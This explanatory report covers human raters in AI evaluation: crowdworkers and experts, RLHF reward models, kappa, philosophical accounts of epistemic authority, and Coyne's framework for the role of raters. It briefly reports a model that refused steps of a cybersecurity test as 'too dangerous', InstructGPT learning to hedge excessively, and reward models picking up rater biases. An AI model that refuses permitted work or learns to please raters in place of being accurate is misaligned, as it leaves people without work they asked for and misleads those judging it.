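# The authority and accountability of human raters in AI evaluation

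## Who are the human raters, and what are their judgements used for?

Human raters judge what an AI system produces or label data for it. Much of this work now concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text by predicting the words that should follow a prompt. A rater might decide whether an answer is harmful, pick the better of two summaries, or write what a good answer would contain. Developers use these judgements to train models. Researchers use the judgements to score finished systems and, increasingly, to test whether a second model can do the scoring instead.

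The research literature tends to call all human raters "annotators". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotators from evaluators. An annotator labels test questions before the model sees them, for instance by marking the right option, while an evaluator judges the model's response. A test with an answer key needs no evaluator, but no formula defines a creative poem, so nobody can write the key in advance and an evaluator has to judge the result. The word "rater" covers both jobs.

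### The people

Crowdworkers take small tasks from a website and work for themselves, often at home. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers find their tasks on sites such as Microworkers, UHRS, Appen and ClickWorker, while companies, call centres and start-ups recruit others. Technology companies in the global North typically send this work to the "Majority World", broadly Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Egyptian study covers data work of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of these people judge chatbot answers and how many do other tasks, such as outlining cars in photographs.

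A newer workforce has professional credentials. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and it looks for astronomers, dermatologists, investment bankers and poets, among many others. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as companies in the same business.

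In academic work the rater is often somebody down the corridor. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people judged long texts written by models. Among the papers that gave any background on their raters, half had recruited experts in the subject, 31% students and 13% the papers' own authors. ("Expert" is the papers' own word for them.)

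Members of the public also rate models. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. These voters decide for themselves whether to take part and need no qualifications. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites Chatbot Arena as a large-scale source of human preferences for comparing models.

### One judgement, from instruction to use

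Developers use human raters when they have no automatic test for what they want. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that a computer can check whether code compiles and prints the right line, so a model can learn to program by trial and error. No such check exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to spell out what counts as doing such jobs well.

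Orders for ratings often go through a vendor, a company that supplies raters or their judgements. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) names Scale AI and Mercor among the firms that sell data to companies building models. The vendor recruits people and assigns them work on an online platform, which it may run itself, as Mercor does.

Each worker may handle only a small part of a project. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the evening job of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, Florida. Her team of forty writes requests for a model, based on invented cases. One request is for the social and developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan, and it comes with interview notes, school records and a medical report. The model drafts the history, a second team judges the draft, and a third adds information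 about the process. Together, the hundreds of people on the project turn professional assessments into training data for the client.

The rater may never learn who that client is. A writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria that made each answer ideal. Tasks took hours and then went to reviewers. Her managers spoke only of "the client" and told her nothing about the project's purpose, so she did not know which model her judgements changed.

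### Forms and uses

Binary judgements, such as harmful or safe, were the most common form in the papers that Mei and colleagues read, appearing in 26% of them. Pairwise comparisons, in which the rater picks the better of two answers, appeared in 22%. Likert scales, which typically run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", also appeared in 22%, and numeric scores in 21%.

The form of a judgement limits what anyone can learn from it. A pairwise vote ranks two answers without showing whether both are dreadful, and the order in which the rater sees them can bias the vote, as Carro and colleagues warn. A score out of ten can show that both answers are bad, but one rater's seven may be another's five. A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria, like the lists Katya wrote, which the rater checks one by one. Free text is the least structured form. One Mercor contractor in Mint's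 story, a video editor from Houston, rates model-generated videos and also writes captions for everything that happens in a clip.

Developers and researchers put these judgements to four main uses. They treat raters' labels on test data as the correct answers when scoring a model. They use raters' preferences to train a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like an answer. They use ratings of finished systems to rank those systems, as on Chatbot Arena. They also use human ratings to check an LLM judge, which is a large language model that grades another model's output, typically against written criteria.

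### How feedback trains a model

The reward model belongs to a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model fresh from its first training reproduces the patterns in the text it has processed, including the abusive ones, and developers use raters' preferences to push it towards better behaviour. The philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the simplest version in four steps:

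1. Raters rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as how harmful they are.
2. Where more than one rater has ranked the same output, the developer combines the rankings, for example by majority rule.
3. From the combined rankings the developer builds a reward model, which can score any output, including outputs that no rater has seen.
4. The developer adjusts the language model through reinforcement learning, so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

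In the usual design of a reward model, the gap between two scores gives the chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. The developer tunes the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices. A rater's judgement therefore affects many cases she never looked at. If raters tend to prefer longer answers regardless of merit, the reward model can learn that preference too. A related method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning and trains the language model on the preferences themselves, but it depends on the raters just as heavily.

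### Gold labels, votes and agreement

Developers can check a rater's work by comparing it with gold labels, which are answers they treat as correct. Coyne points out that a system's designers may supply these labels themselves, in which case a rater who fails the check has simply disagreed with the designers. Gold labels can also come from adjudication, the process of settling disagreements between raters. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), twelve people, from professors to master's students, read 41 papers to establish how they had used human raters. Two readers independently recorded the details of each rating task and discussed their differences, and a third person decided what they could not resolve. In both cases, the gold label is itself a human judgement, made with more care or by people with more authority than the judgements it is used to test.

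Majority vote is cheaper and gives each item the label that most raters chose. Among the papers for which Mei and colleagues learned the number of raters, three was the most common number, followed by two. If two raters disagree, there is no majority. With three, a two-to-one vote yields the same label as a unanimous vote, so the disagreement is lost unless someone keeps the individual votes.

The other common check is inter-rater agreement, which measures how often raters give the same judgement. A bare percentage flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 outputs:

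| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: safe | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 outputs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them says "harmful" 30% of the time. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "harmful" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the outputs and both would say "safe" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

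κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When Mei and colleagues tested the people who would read papers for them, agreement on yes-or-no questions was 81% and kappa was 0.51.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both raters had said "safe" on all 80 outputs where they agreed, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would rise to 0.82 and kappa would drop to −0.11. Kunilovskaya and colleagues got a similar result when their readers checked whether papers gave the raters' country of origin. The readers agreed 88.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was −0.05. Hardly any paper gave the country, and the researchers sensibly do not treat the low alpha as real disagreement.

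Kappa cannot show that the raters are right, because two people who misread the same instruction can agree on wrong answers. If every output in the table really is either harmful or safe, then exactly one rater is correct on each of the 20 outputs where they disagree. On the other 80, they are either both right or both wrong, and the table doesn't show which. Their average accuracy could therefore be anything from 10% to 90% with the same kappa of 0.52.

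### What people still do

LLM judges have taken over much of the rating work. Mei and colleagues counted the papers on long generated texts at EMNLP, a large annual conference in the field, and found that 196 of 355 (55%) used human raters in 2023, compared with 376 of 912 (41%) in 2025. The counts are approximate because three LLMs sorted the papers by majority vote. About half of the 284 papers that people read in full also used an LLM judge. Mei and colleagues chose those 284 because they used human raters, so the sample can't show how many other papers rely on an LLM judge alone.

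Models also label data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks researchers to state whether they used an LLM to evaluate another model's output or to annotate text that no model wrote. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used LLMs for annotation, to extract details from papers. Their best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, matched the adjudicated gold labels 79.9% of the time. Two people had matched each other 79.2% of the time, but that figure measures agreement between individuals, not agreement with the gold labels. The model matched the labels that individual people gave before adjudication 74.8% of the time, which is lower but still close to the human figure. The human work on 41 papers cost about €6,300 in staff time, while the model extracted the same details from 1,603 papers for €8,300, so people seem unlikely to get the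 bulk work back.

People still set the standard and look for things nobody thought to search for. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, recommends using LLM judges to search the long records that AI agents leave behind, but only after researchers have read some transcripts themselves. In the guide's worked example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test. Reading transcripts showed that this was because the model sometimes refused steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search then found a few such refusals, but further reading showed that it had missed others worded differently. The guide also says that LLM judges work best with human oversight and validation.

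*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division of labour in a university team building a chatbot for teachers. One of the researchers joined the team for twelve weeks. Teaching experts supplied model conversations and helped write the criteria, then shared the scoring with developers and an LLM judge.

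How far LLMs can replace human raters depends on the subject. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts that LLM ratings may replace human ones where the stakes are low and what is being measured is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard in safety assessment and mental health. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers two years of rapid growth in medical research on LLM judges. Researchers in the field still assess a judge by how well it agrees with people, often using Cohen's kappa. Checking LLM judges has become a separate job for raters. Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers in which people and an LLM judge scored the same qualities rose from 4% at EMNLP 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025, though they still describe the overall change as a rise. Some supposedly human judgements also come from AI. Mercor told Mint's reporter that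 it had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

Human judgements are nominally the standard for assessing an LLM judge. Suppose the judge passes the pupil's history that a reviewer on Kozak's project has marked down. The usual scoring method counts the disagreement against the judge, though the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. Someone has to decide whose verdict prevails when a rater and a model disagree. If that verdict turns out to be wrong, it may be unclear who is accountable, because a developer, a vendor, a reviewer and a program all contributed to it.

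## What is epistemic authority, and how does it differ from checking?

A person has epistemic authority if others have reason to take her judgement about what is true in place of their own. When a reviewer on Kozak's project marks down a pupil's history that the LLM judge has passed, the developer can replace the judge's verdict with hers or treat hers as one more piece of evidence. Her role may also have been only to approve or reject the judge's grade. Philosophers developed the idea of epistemic authority with doctors, scientists and pastors in mind, and they still disagree about how much of a person's own thinking an authority should displace.

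### From commands to beliefs

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is roughly that people should follow an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than they would by deciding alone. The authority's directive then replaces their own reasons, an effect Raz calls pre-emption. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing her hurry or her fear of a fine. This is practical authority, which governs what people do, and a developer can grant it to raters for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

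The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says that an authority's believing something is a reason to believe it, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons on the matter. A person is justified in deferring like this if she conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead her to the truth, or to a belief that will survive her own later reflection, than working it out herself.

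According to a review of *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in her basic sense. A language model could presumably qualify too. Bell (2026) is more careful in his philosophy master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. On most accounts, a person who testifies must intend to communicate something, and Bell presumes that current AI systems have no intentions. He proposes reasoning about them as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they are, which is enough for comparing a rater with a model.

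### The track-record argument

Raz made his main argument for pre-emption in his book *The Morality of Freedom*, and Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes it at length in order to attack it. It is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a rater marks answers as true or false and is right 90% of the time, while a model doing the same job is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the model is no likelier to be wrong where the rater is wrong than anywhere else. Out of 100 answers, the expected counts are:

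| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Rater wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They differ on 26 answers, and the rater is right on 18 of them, about 69%. If their reliabilities were swapped, she would be right on 8 of the 26, about 31%. So even a judge who is right nine times in ten is wrong in almost a third of her disagreements with this less reliable one.

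A developer who would otherwise rely on the model gets 90 answers right by siding with the rater in every dispute, but only 85 by siding with her in half of the disputes, picked at random. Raz argues that anything short of complete deference preserves some of the mistakes that complete deference would have removed. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that the person deferring has no other relevant information.

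Zagzebski and Lackey both describe an experiment in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash green or red. The light flashes green 75% of the time. People guess green about 75% of the time, which would make them right on about 62.5% of flashes if their guesses were otherwise random. The rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

Lackey replies that a person could do as well as the rats without setting any evidence aside, by treating the authority's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs their own view. The arithmetic supports Lackey. If true and false answers are equally common, the rater's verdict counts 9 to 1 for her answer and the model's counts 4 to 1 for the opposite answer. Together they give odds of 9 to 4 in the rater's favour, or the same 69% chance that she is right. A developer who weighs the two verdicts therefore sides with the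 rater every time, just as one who pre-empts does.

The developer who pre-empts ignores the model's verdict, so should be 90% confident in the rater's label whether or not the model agreed. The developer who weighs both verdicts should be 69% confident in the label when the model disagreed and 97% confident when it agreed. The 97% figure comes from the 74 answers on which the rater and model agree, of which they get 72 right. Anyone deciding which labels to recheck needs the separate figures for agreement and disagreement.

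In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger argued that the doctrine of pre-emption gives especially bad results when the authority and the other person already hold the same belief. The person would have to set aside her own good reasons just when an expert had given her grounds to trust them.

### Shared errors and uneven difficulty

The 69% depends on the errors being independent. If both accuracies stay the same but the model is also wrong on 8 of the 10 answers that the rater gets wrong, they differ on only 14 answers, and the rater is right on 12 of them, or 86%. The model's agreement then does little to confirm the rater's answer. They agree on 86 answers and are right on 78 of them, or 91%, which is hardly better than the rater's 90% on her own.

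Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the general rule. A second opinion adds weight to the first only if the second person is likelier to agree when the claim is true than when it is false:

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

A guru's blind follower fails this condition because he agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. He is as reliable as the guru, but his opinion adds no evidence. Models can fail it too. If two independent models, each right 80% of the time, both contradict the rater, the odds that she is right are 9 to 16, so she is probably wrong. If the second model is a copy of the first, the odds go back to 9 to 4 in her favour. A developer therefore learns little from counting how many people or models agree without knowing how each reached its answer.

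Average accuracy can also hide differences between kinds of question. Suppose half the answers concern everyday matters, on which the rater is right 99% of the time and the model 70%. The other half are technical, and on those the rater is right 81% of the time and the model 90%. Their averages are still 90% and 80%. If their errors are independent within each half, the rater is right in 98% of the disputes about everyday matters but only 32% of the technical ones. Overall she is right in 68% of disputes, so a developer who looked only at that total would miss the difference.

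This also weakens the case for complete deference. Following the rater everywhere yields 90% accuracy, while following her on everyday answers and the model on technical ones yields 94.5%. Lackey makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that following the authority except where one knows better will beat always following it. To do this, the developer has to know which questions are the exceptions.

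### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks an expert's word is always evidence to weigh, even when it is very strong evidence. She compares experts to witnesses at a trial, where both sides may call an expert and the jurors still think for themselves after hearing the testimony.

Lackey worries most about authorities who say something outrageous. If a churchgoer takes her pastor as an authority on morals and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, pre-emption requires her to set aside everything she knows to the contrary. Zagzebski replies that a patient whose physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can stop regarding the physician as an authority. But the patient can only see that the advice is absurd by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, which Lackey says is weighing. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports Thomas Grundmann's partial answer, that a layperson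 can test an authority without drawing on knowledge of the subject, by checking whether other authorities disagree or whether the reasoning contains a logical mistake. Jäger notes that these checks may turn up nothing in a thoroughly corrupt community.

An authority may also not know something the other person knows. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly one leg of a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without giving a reason. Bocheński did as he was told. His calculations may have been good, and the instructor may never have considered them.

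If experts are advisers, they need to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda knows the diagnosis is correct, but she has seen none of the test results and could not explain it if the patient asked. Lackey thinks Matilda should not assert it as an expert. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's critique is in a similar position, even when the critique is right. A pairwise vote gives the developer no reasons to examine.

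The case for deference is strongest when people are unreliable at weighing evidence themselves. Lackey describes someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If that person weighs the colleague's verdict against her own impressions, the weighing itself may be sexist, so she would do better to take the colleague's word. Lackey gives this example as part of an argument she goes on to reject, but it still has some force. Her earlier *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* took a milder view, rejecting both a general policy of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own and one of always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's. Some critics of Zagzebski, including Jäger, allow such replacement, known as pre-emption, when a person is clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable.

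For a developer, weighing a rater's judgement looks like a better default than deferring to it. Keeping the model's label next to the rater's takes almost no effort, and comparing the two shows which labels are doubtful. Deference makes more sense where the developer has reason to distrust its own judgement, for instance about insults that nobody on its staff has faced.

### Being an authority and being treated as one

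All this assumes that somebody knows which person is right 90% of the time. Jäger distinguishes an authority in fact, who really is in a much better position to judge, from a person whom others merely believe to be in one. He requires the advantage to be substantial, so he would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority also depends on the subject, the time and the other person. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without knowing much zoology.

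Goldman similarly distinguishes experts from people with a reputation for expertise, and asks how a novice could tell them apart when two of them disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of bias, and past record. None is easy to use. A novice often cannot follow the arguments, and an expert who replies quickly and smoothly may just be a practised debater. Goldman thinks credentials ultimately rest on agreement with whoever awarded them. Bias is sometimes easier to spot. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

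Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. Scoring that record seems to require already knowing the answers, but he points out that some claims become checkable later. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on that day can check by looking up. A developer can score raters in the same way when later events reveal the right answer. If the only answer key is a set of gold labels, the developer still needs a reason to trust the people who set them.

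### Three tests

Validation means confirming or rejecting a verdict that someone or something else has proposed. It can be worth paying for. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a checker approves 95% of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. About 88% of the approved answers are then correct. If the checker instead approves 95% of both kinds, the figure stays at 80%, because her approval doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

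Three tests help to tell whether a rater is exercising authority or validating.

- Who frames the question? An authority can object that the question leaves out something essential. A validator has to approve or reject what is on the screen.
- Who speaks first? The output being rated always exists before the rating, so what matters is whether the rater reaches her own view of the right answer before she sees anyone else's. If an LLM judge's score is already showing, her verdict may partly echo it.
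- Whose verdict stands after disagreement? If the developer keeps her label only when it matches the gold label or the LLM judge, she has confirmed a result that she had no power to change.

The last test is the most important, but it can mislead when used alone, because a label also stands when nobody reviews it. All three tests concern how the developer treats a rater, so a rater can pass them all without knowing anything about the subject.

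Suppose a parent asks a model how much of a medicine to give a small child, and the model names a dose. A pharmacist tries to work out the dose herself before reading the answer. She finds that the parent never gave the child's weight, says that no safe answer is possible without it, and marks the model down for giving a figure. If her mark stands, the developer has treated her as an authority, and on this subject she very probably is one. If she had seen only a proposed grade and two buttons to accept or reject it, her job would have been validation, even though she knew just as much about medicines.

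A generalist grading the same answer may have the same screen and the same power to fail it as an expert. Without training, she can still catch a contradiction or a dose as absurd as Zagzebski's 4,000 pills. With a dosing table, she can also check whether the numbers match, much as anyone can step outside and see whether a comet an astronomer predicted has appeared, but she is then relying on whoever wrote the table. If the developer accepts her verdict on anything the table doesn't cover, it is treating her as an authority she is not.

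The third rater is judging whether a slur aimed at her own group is offensive. She is better placed than anyone to say whether it offends her, and a developer who overruled her on that would be making a mistake. But that is a separate question from whether it offends most of the group. Coyne notes that a rater can supply evidence about a community's views either by being good at detecting them or by belonging to a representative pool, which one person cannot form alone. Jäger mentions a related hazard, crediting people with more knowledge than they claim. Students kept consulting Uma Narayan, an Indian professor at a Western university, about goddess-worship rituals, which were not her field.

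If the question is whether the slur is offensive apart from anyone's reaction to it, there may be no independent answer to score her against, and so no track record to calculate. If two members of the group disagree, pre-emption gives the developer no way to choose between them, as Lackey observes of rival authorities in general. Weighing their judgments at least lets the developer ask each of them why. Whether the model should ever be able to print the word is a separate decision about what to do, and a person can be right about the insult without having any standing to make that decision.

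## What role do developers give to raters' judgements?

A developer that asks raters whether a language model should ever print a slur could want one of three things. It might want them to apply a policy it has already settled. It might want to learn something from them, such as how offensive people find the word. Or it might want them to make the decision. Coyne calls these the extension, evidence and authority models of annotation, and he argues that developers seldom make clear which one they are using. (His "models" are ways of understanding the rater's job, not AI systems.)

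### Apply, inform or decide

Under the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A rater should answer as she thinks the designers would. If they disagree with her answer, they have no reason to keep it, because she was trying to reproduce their view.

Under the evidence model, a rater's judgement can give developers a reason to change their minds. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community believes or prefers. Epistemic authority, however great, fits this model, because even a pharmacist whom developers believe without question is still supplying evidence about the dose.

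Under the authority model, raters have practical authority, meaning that their decision gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct. For Coyne, the decision counts because of who the raters are, whereas evidence would count because of what they say. He compares the raters to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer.

He doesn't think a lone rater has this authority just because she was given the job. The raters must be a random or representative selection of the general population, and the developers probably also have to consent to being bound. They seldom consent explicitly, but he thinks the way they set up the job can imply consent. The raters' discretion also has limits. If they are deciding what counts as harmful, their answer has to be a reasonable view of harm.

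Coyne argues that when raters are asked a question like "is this harmful?", many cases are so open-ended that answering is closer to making a decision than to giving evidence. If a rater is asked only which output she prefers, her answer may not be evidence of any fact beyond that preference.

### What each model requires

The choice affects whom a developer should recruit, what it should ask them, and what it should do with the answers. Coyne's main recommendations are:

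| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| What to ask | Which output fits company policy? | Is this true, given what you know? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
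| How to check answers | The designers' gold labels, or inter-rater agreement | Inter-rater agreement | Neither | Neither |
| How to combine answers | One label, such as the majority's | Usually one label | Keep the proportions | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose 100 randomly chosen members of the public judge whether a song lyric is offensive, and 60 of them say it is. If they were trying to apply the designers' view, the other 40 have probably misread it, and the majority label is enough. A majority label can also work for questions of fact, since three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. But if the developer wants to know what the public thinks, it needs the 60% figure, which a label of "offensive" leaves out. If the 100 people have authority, their vote decides what the system will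 do. The 40 may then have reason to accept a result they dislike, particularly if they have a chance of winning other votes.

The same choice affects training. In the usual reward model, a 60% preference for one output over another corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between their scores. If the developer records only which output won, training on that comparison alone would widen the gap as far as possible, towards predicting that everybody prefers the winner.

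Coyne argues that raters who represent a population should not be judged by whether they agree, because a divided population should give divided answers. If a developer dropped the 40 dissenters, its dataset would be more consistent but would misrepresent the public.

### Which models can work together

Raters cannot both extend a developer's judgement and have authority of their own. Raters with authority have to be independent of the developer, but a developer using the extension model selects people who agree with it, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when their judgements differ from its own. If a company convened a representative group and then removed everyone who disagreed with its policy, the remaining members would no longer represent the public, and their vote would only repeat the company's existing view.

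Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a rater can't reliably follow two standards that give different answers. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want to follow an outside standard. If a company's policy on medicines is to accept whatever is actually safe, a rater has to find out what is safe in order to apply it, so the company should hire pharmacists as raters.

A judgement can both serve as evidence and have authority. Coyne borrows an example from the political philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

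### Three systems from 2022

Coyne tests his framework on some of the papers that established training with human feedback. His clearest example of extension is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. To hire a team of about 40 raters, they compared candidates' judgements with their own, using a rough cut-off of 75% agreement, and marked candidates' sample answers to sensitive prompts, looking for about 6 out of 7.

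The same passage also says, in a part Coyne doesn't quote, that the system is aligned to the raters' preferences. The data support this wider description, since the raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time and so can't all have been reproducing a single view. Most comparisons had just one rater, so no majority could outvote her. Where the instructions didn't settle a comparison, her own preference presumably went into the training data. The screening didn't produce an unusually united group either, since a second set of raters from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

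The InstructGPT researchers still had a great deal of influence over the raters' judgements. They told raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also told raters to reward humility about what the system could know. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. If so, the instruction to reward humility led InstructGPT to hedge more than the researchers intended.

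Coyne places an assistant that Anthropic built the same year under the evidence model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the system, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. The workers and the researchers later agreed on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, when tossing a coin would give 50%. That would be a poor result for extension. Under the evidence model, it could be either a warning about the workers or a sign that they had noticed things the researchers missed.

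Some details fit the evidence model less well. The crowd was small, with roughly 20 people producing about 80% of the data when the researchers first assessed their workers. Bai and colleagues did not use gold labels, partly because they were hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so agreement was a poor guide to quality.

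The researchers also guided the workers by discussing difficult cases with a regular group of them on the messaging service Slack and by supplying worked examples. In one example, the assistant quotes an exact fare for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, which it could not have known, and workers were told never to reward such an answer. The researchers also warned that the assistant often invents web links, yet workers often preferred answers containing links that didn't work. Their judgements were therefore weak evidence of whether an answer was true, even if they showed which answers workers liked. The researchers doubted that human feedback was the best way to make a system honest.

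Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is harder to classify. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained it to follow 23 rules, as they describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Each rater saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several possible replies.

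Coyne classes raters' judgements about whether a system broke a rule as evidence, because the question sounds objective. But the researchers wrote the rules themselves, after reading earlier work on harmful language and consulting an in-house legal expert about professional advice. One rule forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment. Whether a remark about pension funds breaks this rule depends largely on what the researchers meant, so the rater is at least partly extending the researchers' judgement.

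Raters still disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken rules, even after a tutorial and comprehension checks. Glaese and colleagues attribute this to some ambiguous requirements and to raters often not knowing enough to tell whether the evidence supported a claim. Designers can clarify ambiguous rules, but they need better-informed raters to address the lack of knowledge.

### From raters to the people who write the principles

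Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced human feedback on harmlessness with feedback from an AI system, but kept human feedback for helpfulness. As Coyne describes the method, people choose a set of principles, the "constitution", and a language model applies them to outputs. He says that no annotators are involved, which is true of the harmlessness judgements but not of the whole original system.

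The decision about what counts as harmful moves to whoever writes the principles. Coyne regards the principles as an extension of the designers' judgement, because they are specific enough to carry the designers' preferences. The language model then interprets them using patterns from its training text, which may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both. Sparrow's rules are similarly specific, which is another reason to think its raters partly extend the researchers' judgement. Unlike with Sparrow, however, a developer that rewrites a principle doesn't have to explain the change to raters.

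In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside body chooses the principles. Coyne says designers select this body because it is representative or has some other feature that makes it legitimate. The language model then extends the body's judgements instead of the designers'. He thinks this version probably mixes authority with evidence.

This gives the public more influence than it had over the original constitution, but that influence is over principles rather than individual cases. Most people could support a principle against harmful stereotypes and still disagree about which jokes break it. The language model that the developer chose settles those disagreements. In another variant, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model extracts principles from judgements that people have already made.

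### Three ways to get it wrong

Coyne names three failures that follow from mixing his models carelessly. One is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other, as when a developer asks about community standards and then removes raters who disagree with its staff. He finds minor cases in two of the 2022 projects. Anthropic's Slack discussions weakened the independent judgement it wanted, though he accepts that they may have been necessary. OpenAI chose raters partly for agreement with its researchers, but it also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

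The criticism of OpenAI seems too harsh. If the researchers wanted to catch insults they would miss themselves, their policy already pointed to an outside standard, and raters needed outside knowledge to apply it. Coyne allows this exception.

Fragmentation occurs when the instructions don't specify the raters' role. One rater guesses at company policy, another at public opinion, and a third gives her own view, so the training data mix all three. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless, but he leaves out the fairly detailed definitions that come with it. For instance, a helpful answer should not assume that "football" means American football. For borderline cases, however, the same instructions have the rater choose the output she would rather receive herself, so the problem is real even though the line he quotes isn't the best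 example of it.

He suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters often disagree. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because researchers also disagree, and they presumably have a good idea of what they want. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

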